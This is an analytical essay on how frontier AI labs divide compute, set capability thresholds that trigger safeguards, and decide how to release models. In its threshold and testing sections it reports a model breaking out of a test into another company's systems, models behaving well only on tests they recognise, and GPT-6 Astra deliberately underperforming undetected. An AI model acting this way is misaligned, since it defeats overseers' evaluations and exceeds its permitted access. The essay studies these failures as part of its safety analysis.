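Repeating the pilot at the same size doesn't help, because the error comes from the model's size, not chance. Trials at several sizes can help. Suppose the current design has a loss of 0.6·C^(−0.10) + 0.5 and a new one has a loss of 0.57·C^(−0.09) + 0.5, where C is compute. The new design is better by 0.030 at 1 unit of compute, by 0.013 at 10 units and by 0.002 at 100. It is better in all three trials, but its lead shrinks as compute grows. At a million units it is worse by 0.014, so a lab that had tested only at 1 unit would have chosen the wrong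 design for a run that large.

Larger pilots are more informative but use more computing power, so labs can run them for only a few ideas. The ranking matters even for small experiments because labs must still choose which of the successful ideas get the chips needed to test whether they work at a useful size.

### Backing reasoning models before the evidence was clear

OpenAI's work on reasoning models began as an unpopular bet, according to Chen. By 2023 the company was successfully pretraining large models and then training them to be useful in conversation. Colleagues asked why they should do anything else when they had, as Chen later put it, "a machine that works". If training models to reason step by step succeeded, OpenAI could get better answers from its models without making them larger.

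Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, with much of the early conviction about the project. He says that even with their support, it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it.

Pachocki chose mathematics to measure whether the approach was working, because a problem can be as hard as anyone likes and still have a definite answer. The early models could not solve even simple problems, so they had obvious room to improve. The researchers also followed the models' results in programming contests. Chen, who coaches the US team for an international contest, remembers the meeting where he saw that a model had passed his level. It passed Pachocki's within another month or two. Leaders had committed to the project before they had strong evidence, but they could have cut it back if these scores had stopped rising.

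OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In Kaplan's comparison, it scored well above GPT-4o on Anthropic's capabilities index despite having the same pretraining loss. Reasoning is now a standard part of frontier models.

The story is weaker evidence for trusting leaders' instincts than it may appear, because OpenAI's leaders talk about the unpopular bet that succeeded, and no public list exists of the ones that failed. Chen says failed bets produce useful write-ups, but these stay inside the company, so outsiders can't tell how often conviction at OpenAI turns out to be right.

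### GPT-4.5 and the return to pretraining

While the reasoning project was still unproven, OpenAI was also preparing a much larger pretraining run. In a discussion the company published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team said they had begun about two years earlier, aiming to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. They did large trial runs first but still started the final run with problems unsolved. Some faults that are too rare to notice in a small run cause constant trouble across tens of thousands of chips.

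OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not lead on reasoning tests. OpenAI was short of chips, so only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan had access at first. Developers paid 30 times as much for input text as they did with GPT-4o. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers in July and offered the much cheaper GPT-4.1 as a replacement.

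Pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a clearly better loss than GPT-4o, and the team thought the run had reached its goal. But GPT-4.5 gained only 10 points over GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, while o1 had gained 15.5. Capability indices include many problems in mathematics, science and coding, where reasoning helps most, so they may understate GPT-4.5's strengths. Still, its price was hard to justify for a customer paying by the token.

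A pilot could have accurately predicted GPT-4.5's loss without predicting this outcome, because the value of a training run also depends on what else the lab could do with the chips. Reasoning models became a proven alternative after the team began planning GPT-4.5 but before the model was ready.

Chen disagrees with those who concluded that pretraining had run its course, pointing out that people have announced the end of scaling many times and that better engineering or a new idea has always removed the obstacle. OpenAI strengthened its pretraining team in the second half of 2025, and its pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The disappointment of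 2025 was therefore a poor guide to what a large base model could achieve once OpenAI had better pretraining methods and could add reasoning to it.

### Closing Sora to free compute

A lab can also take computing power away from a project after it has become a product. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in September 2025. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the app and the service for developers. A deal with Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters, ended before any money was paid.

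Sora cost about $1 million a day to operate, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). That is a lot for an app with a shrinking audience but little for a frontier lab. Anthropic, for example, spent an average of about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026. The operating cost alone probably does not explain OpenAI's decision to cut Sora.

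Brockman gave a fuller explanation on the Big Technology Podcast, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis. He said Sora's models belong to a different "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, so OpenAI had to develop two kinds of model at once. Its two highest priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and it did not have enough compute even for those. OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it uses the same underlying technology as GPT, and improvements to one can help the other. The company retained Sora's research team but moved it to simulating the physical world for robotics.

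Hassabis had told the interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, that Google's image generator, Nano Banana, felt closer to general intelligence than anything else the company had, because a model that draws a scene has to understand how objects interact. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on GPT, Brockman replied "absolutely" and said that a lab has to choose. Google can more easily pursue both approaches. If models that learn from video turn out to be essential, OpenAI will have given up some of its lead in them for a product line that was short of chips in 2026.

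### How much goes to research and how much to users

Chen said in 2025 that OpenAI uses more compute for exploring ideas than for training the models it releases. Outside estimates support this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. The final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of the $5 billion, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

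Anthropic's prospectus allows a more recent estimate, though it does not separate experiments from final runs. Tom's Hardware worked out these figures:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
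| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude, up from about 50% a year earlier. Internal use includes agents that help with research and any other work that staff give to Claude.

These figures complicate an account that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described a simplified lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving customers. Customers pay $150 billion, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If customers want only $90 billion worth of service, serving them takes $30 billion of compute, which leaves $70 billion for research, and the lab loses $10 billion. If they want $210 billion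 worth, serving them takes $70 billion of compute, which leaves $30 billion for research, and profit rises to $110 billion. Amodei concluded that a lab chooses how much compute to buy but that demand determines the split.

Anthropic reports that customers consistently wanted more computing power than it could supply, yet the share going to research and internal use rose. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, so moving chips from research to customers would have been very profitable in the short run. Anthropic evidently chose not to, presumably because it thought a better model next year was worth more than the extra sales.

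Amodei also gave diminishing returns as a reason not to put everything into research. Raising research's share from 50% to 70% gives the lab 1.4 times as much compute for training, but on a scaling curve with an exponent of 0.1, that would remove only about 3% of the reducible loss. The same money might do more good serving customers or paying engineers. But a lab that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers to one that had not. He therefore expects labs to settle well away from either extreme.

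### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

A lab can divide only the chips it has, and it has to order most of them one to two years ahead. Amodei warned that ordering too many could bankrupt a company. When he spoke in February, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, and a company that had ordered $1 trillion of compute would owe four times its revenue. Misjudging the timing of growth by a single year could be enough to bankrupt it. He therefore accepts some risk of having too little compute and turning customers away.

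At a conference in December 2025, Amodei criticised other companies for taking too much risk with their AI spending, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He accused some of "YOLOing", or spending with little regard for the future. The Decoder interpreted his remarks as aimed at competitors like OpenAI.

Brockman worries more about having too little compute. After ChatGPT launched, his team asked how much to buy, and he answered, "All of it." OpenAI estimates what its models will be able to do in six, 12 and 18 months, and then how much people will want to use them. In June, he suggested that if the labs' models keep improving at a similar pace, the lab with the most compute will win, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

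In 2026, demand at Anthropic turned out closer to Brockman's expectations. Amodei had guessed that 2026 revenue would be between $20 billion and $50 billion, according to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*. He seems to have meant the annual rate, since he put 2025 at $8 billion to $10 billion but actual revenue that year was $4.6 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. It had ordered its compute 12 to 18 months earlier and could not expand it as fast as demand grew, so revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The profit fits Amodei's remark that AI labs make money when they have underestimated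 demand.

One good year does not settle the disagreement, because Amodei worries about the harm that a single large overestimate could do to a lab. But his company has become much less cautious. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. Tom's Hardware puts the total for all the deals named in the prospectus at roughly $800 billion over about ten years. The five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, so revenue would have to grow by more than half from its third-quarter rate just to match them.

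Other published totals are lower, partly because they count different things. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions against treating the larger figure as a fixed debt, because it combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

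How easily a lab can leave a computing contract can matter as much as the contract's size. Anthropic cannot leave its five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, worth about $161 billion, except in a default. Either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it can rent more chips at short notice, usually at a higher price, if demand exceeds what it has ordered. If demand falls short, it can give up the SpaceXAI capacity, but it will still be paying for most of the rest into the 2030s.

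## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

Labs that have ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power need revenue from new models, and they lose customers if a rival releases a model first. Both give them a reason to continue when a model looks dangerous. The leading labs have tried to limit this pressure by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability defined in advance at which they say they will require stronger safeguards or stop.

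To set a threshold, a lab names a dangerous ability, a way to test for it, and the safeguards the lab must have in place before it continues. For example, a lab may decide that if a model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without filters that block requests for such help and security that prevents theft of the weights. Experts then test whether each new model gives that kind of help.

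The lab sets these thresholds early because its judgement is likely to be worse later. Once a model is finished, every week of delay costs money, and the people weighing the evidence may have spent months building the model. They can easily explain away a borderline result. An early commitment also gives safety and security teams a deadline. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the successes of its policy.

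Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies are voluntary, although OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit newer laws in California and the EU. Some companies promise much less than others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on accountability in 12 companies' policies but conditions for halting development in only eight.

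### What the three companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
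|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who then inform the board and a separate trust | An unnamed "governance function" |
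| Release | Safeguards from the High level up | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and a published case that the benefits justify the risks | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Internal use | Safeguards before large-scale use if hacking ability is High; for every danger at Critical | Risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Safeguards only for "high-risk" use, and only for AI research and misalignment |
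| Further training | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; delays in some cases that depend on rivals | Security for the model's weights only |

OpenAI tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with warning scores set in advance, on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a longer investigation by experts. The group considers all the evidence, so a warning score alone does not determine the rating.

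OpenAI did not say what safeguards would be good enough to end the halt at Critical, the framework's strictest rule. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, 11 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI tightened its safeguards before releasing Astra in September, but it had to decide what was sufficient when it already had the model and wanted to launch it, which is the situation an advance commitment is supposed to avoid.

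People also disagreed about whether an OpenAI model had already reached Critical in July, when it broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving an attacker control of an operating system. Either reading fits the definition, which refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected systems.

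Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, which helps explain why its policy did not require it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at hacking. A policy of this kind covers only the dangers it lists, so Anthropic had to rely on its judgement for the rest.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its released models and some internal ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, whom NDTV identifies as Sam McCandlish, approve the report and decide whether development should continue.

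Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model prompts a closer investigation before it becomes dangerous. This safety margin has to grow with the pace of progress. If models gain one point a month on some scale of ability and the company tests them every four months, an alert four points below the critical level is just enough. If the pace doubles, a model could be below the alert at one test and almost four points past the critical level at the next. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. Anthropic used to aim for a fixed margin, a sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), but gave it up in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support one.

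If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework does not specify who judges that argument. A review of the document, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement on earlier versions, but with a thin section on governance and limited outside accountability.

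### Two ways to define runaway research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster research would bring every other danger sooner. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways. It can be an agent that is better at research than any human scientist, though OpenAI does not say how it would measure this. Or it can produce a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

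OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. If "several months" means six, a lab would go through six or seven generations at full speed before it met the definition. It would also make a lot of progress while speeding up. Suppose the pace rises steadily from the 2024 rate to five times that rate over one year, then stays there for six months. The first year would bring as much progress as three years at the 2024 rate, and the next six months would add another two and a half years' worth. By the time OpenAI confirmed that it had crossed the threshold, 18 months after the speedup began, its models would have advanced as much as they would in five and a half years at the 2024 rate.

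OpenAI's High level comes much earlier. A model reaches it when, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, its effect is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI came close to testing this directly in a small poll, where nearly all the researchers preferred its newest model to such an engineer. But a model that reaches High for self-improvement needs only stronger security. OpenAI has no numerical threshold between High and a fivefold acceleration.

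Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects twice the usual rate of progress in its models' overall abilities, that automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress. The usual rate is either what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

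Doubling the rate of progress is a larger change than it sounds because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. A year at double speed would have to match two normal years, a gain of 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output would probably not be enough to achieve that.

In the earlier example, the pace rises steadily from one to five times the old rate over a year, so it doubles after three months. Because Anthropic's definition includes expected progress, the company could act then or sooner. If it waited until progress over a full year had doubled, it would act after eight or nine months. Under OpenAI's rule, the same lab would take 18 months.

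| What happens | OpenAI's one-fifth rule | Anthropic's dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, mainly because of AI, and is likely to speed up further | Not met | Met |
| Anthropic expects this but has not yet observed it | Not met | Met |
| Progress doubles because of more chips and staff | Not met | Not met |
| AI triples research output, but problems get harder and progress stays at its old pace | Not met | Not met |
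| AI makes progress five times as fast for six months | Met | Met much earlier |

Anthropic clarified the fourth case in July. It reasons that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, the trend may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The danger is that those factors could change. A lab in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and a new supply of chips might be enough to start the acceleration.

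Google DeepMind defines two critical levels for AI research, without a numerical threshold for either. A model reaches the lower level when the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the higher level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind may judge both partly from its own experience of using AI in research. It argues this is reasonable because outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into such research than it does.

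### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's policy. Her own conclusion, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, was that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought it only plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

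*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed its position within weeks, mainly in documents for its stock market listing. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

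The two November statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's whole research effort. Anthropic and Cotra therefore agree that the company has met its threshold, but Cotra relied on progress that METR had measured, while Anthropic relies partly on forecasts. Acting on a forecast makes sense when the evidence arrives late, and benchmark scores reflect research that the lab has already done. But the public cannot check the forecasts. METR saw some for a future model, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing them publicly. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

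Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy sets out work that it plans to do at this level:

- ambitious research on security against the world's best-equipped attackers
- central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including studies of its internal workings
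- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bug hunters do

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a version of the last goal, for its biological weapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months early. The threshold therefore seems to have worked as a deadline for at least one safeguard. Anthropic has said that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work.

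### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

Each company leaves itself some room to respond if other developers have weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements for a given danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released, or built, a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

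Google DeepMind can take rivals into account when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If an equally capable public model has few safeguards, the company assumes that its own model adds little risk. It also recommends security levels for the whole industry and may accept lower ones if similar models elsewhere have weaker security. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

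The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from one model, a second company's filters protect few people and still get in the way of legitimate users. But such clauses can weaken standards across the industry. If several labs keep their safeguards only slightly above those of the least careful one, that lab in effect sets the standard for them all. Mowshowitz's remark in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "Reality does not grade on a curve" applies here, because a model can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe.

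The argument is much weaker for models that might escape human control, because each lab adds to the total risk. If two labs each run a 5% risk of losing control of a model, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misuse, but not among the factors for AI research and misalignment. OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers the company tracks, including self-improvement.

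### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule, which applied whatever other labs did. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

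Anthropic replaced it on 24 February with a distinction between what it plans to do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its main reason was that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful lab paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

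Anthropic also argued that it could no longer specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough. The old policy required it to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A rule requiring a pause whenever safety was in doubt was therefore becoming more likely to apply.

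Anthropic has retained a commitment to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has built or will soon build a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before it continues. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic must match their level of safety. Anthropic has not promised to stop if rivals are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

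These conditions depend on information that labs rarely have about each other. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether a condition applies. Unlike an unconditional promise to pause, a promise to be careful if others are careful can give rivals a reason to cooperate, but only if each lab can check what the others are doing.

Critics object that a company isn't bound by a rule it can rewrite when the rule becomes inconvenient. They had an earlier example from 2023, when Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would call for it, before it reached the third. By the time it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had dropped the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson, asked about the missing definition, called the 2023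 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had published the change, but in a marked-up copy of the policy that few people were likely to read. The article questions what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson pushed back when Obsolete asked the company a similar question.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects labs to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. He would still prefer labs to honour their thresholds in doubtful cases, because otherwise outsiders cannot rely on those thresholds.

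Anthropic's argument about a lone pause is plausible, but the company could have foreseen the problem in 2023, when it made the promise despite already having rivals. The promise mattered most in the case Anthropic has now excluded, when stopping would hurt the company and others might not follow. Anthropic was at least open about the change before it needed to use it, which is better than breaking the rule in a crisis.

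Anthropic's board must approve every revision of the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The public can therefore see each revision, but the company can still make one easily. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes added checks on the company. In April, for instance, it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. It also revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July, four months before deciding that it had met the threshold. The July change narrowed the definition by excluding cases in which overall progress is not speeding up.

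### Tests that no longer give a clear answer

A threshold is easiest to apply while models are still well below it. If a model fails simple research tasks, it can't replace a research team. But Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are now saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. The tests therefore can't show whether a model is near the threshold or far beyond it. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before. It now has to infer where its models stand relative to the threshold from the overall rate of progress, which is slower to measure and open to more interpretations.

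A threshold also helps only if the safeguards it triggers work. The same commentary points out that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that protect against chemical and biological misuse. The company had identified the danger and chosen a safeguard, but had not noticed earlier that the safeguard was incomplete.

Tests are also less reliable when models recognise them. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real situations, and a lab gives it 300 realistic tests. If the model can't tell them from real work, the chance that the lab sees no misbehaviour is about 5%. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the chance rises to about 74%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

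A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests. If this happens, OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. But OpenAI first has to notice that the model is underperforming, and its researchers found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes do so without being detected. If a lab always assumed the worst, it would have to treat most strong models as if they had crossed the threshold.

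An outside judge would have less reason to interpret doubtful evidence in the lab's favour, but would not solve these technical problems. None of the three companies lets an outsider decide whether it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI brings in independent testers if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. For GPT-5.5, outside groups tested biological and hacking abilities but not self-improvement.

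If an Anthropic risk report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must read the full report and publish an assessment. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They can disagree publicly but can't block a decision.

METR's reviews show why access matters. METR accepted the low risk rating in Anthropic's February report because of evidence beyond the report, and would probably have disagreed with the rating otherwise. Its review of the August report came too late to affect decisions about the models that report covered. Anthropic's assessment applied to models as of 15 July, and METR published its doubts about the threshold on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training three more unreleased models.

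## Release and restricted access

A threshold policy specifies which safeguards a dangerous model needs, but the lab still has to decide who gets the model and what they may do with it. Its options range from keeping the model for its own staff to letting anyone download it.

| Form of release | Example | What the lab can still change | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | "Model 2", an Anthropic research model | Which staff and agents use the model, and for what | Code and training data the model has already produced |
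| Chosen partners | Claude Mythos Preview | The list of partners and the permitted uses | What the partners have already learned |
| Paid access with filters | Claude Fable 5 | The filters, individual accounts or the whole service | Answers that customers have saved |
| General access | The free version of ChatGPT | The same | Saved answers, from far more people, most of whom the lab knows little about |
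| Published weights | GPT-2 from November 2019 | Nothing about the copies people have downloaded | The model itself |

In every row but the last, the lab can withdraw the model within hours, but a rival may already have copied the model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Any customer might be doing this.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful models with published weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), researchers and startups reply that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress. The article also points out that closed labs stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open models.

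A lab can release one model in two forms at once, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, the less restricted form, and Anthropic checks who they are. Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on one test of scientific research and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%, so Fable's tighter restrictions make little difference on that kind of work.

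### Three early decisions to wait

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought this wise, but much of the industry scoffed. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned that it had little control over the timing, because in August two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

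OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by nine months over concern that it could be dangerous. The model now looks harmless. *Too dangerous to release*, a news feature about Mythos, describes it as able to complete rudimentary sentences. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) still considers the concern highly reasonable for its time, because OpenAI did not know what effect such a model would have.

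OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the system card, it listed concerns including disinformation, help with weapons and people trusting false answers. It hired more than 50 outside experts to look for problems and trained the model to refuse prohibited requests more often. The tests still missed some problems, which appeared after Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot was insulting some users and declaring love to others. Microsoft found that long conversations triggered this behavior, so it limited conversations to five turns.

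Those seven months of testing seem worthwhile, since they made the model safer and the rest of the field had not caught up by the time it came out. A lab could hardly test for that long today without falling behind, because OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less time.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude more widely in March 2023, on the same day that GPT-4 launched, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

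The race that Anthropic feared began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed it by a few months, and probably lost the company its best chance of leading the consumer market. Nobody can tell whether the delay did any good. The episode shows that one lab cannot keep an ability from the public for long by holding back its own model if other labs are close to having it.

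### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI moved away from the thinking behind its GPT-2 decision. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected AI to become dangerous at a single moment, and thought a lab could practise for that moment only by treating weak models with great caution. OpenAI now sees progress as a series of gradually better systems and believes that a lab makes the next one safe by learning from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The argument assumes that society adapts to AI by using it, that real use reveals faults, and that small steps are safer than large ones.

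Society seems to adapt to AI mostly by using it. Schools, for example, began to rethink homework after their students had ChatGPT. But some harm comes faster than people can adapt. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in a company's software, and the company can fix 50 a week. If attackers get the model on the same day as the company, they have almost 20 weeks to exploit the flaws that remain, and they may need only one. If the company gets the model 20 weeks earlier, it can fix all 1,000 first. The order in which people get access matters more against this kind of danger than how familiar the public is with AI.

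There is strong evidence that real use reveals faults, and Bing is a good example. Wide use also exposes rare faults that testing is likely to miss. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a lab that tests 10,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million users with one conversation each will run into it about ten times. Finding a fault this way does little harm if it is a rude answer, but if it is working advice on a biological weapon, ten people may have the advice before the lab notices, and anyone who wanted it has no reason to complain.

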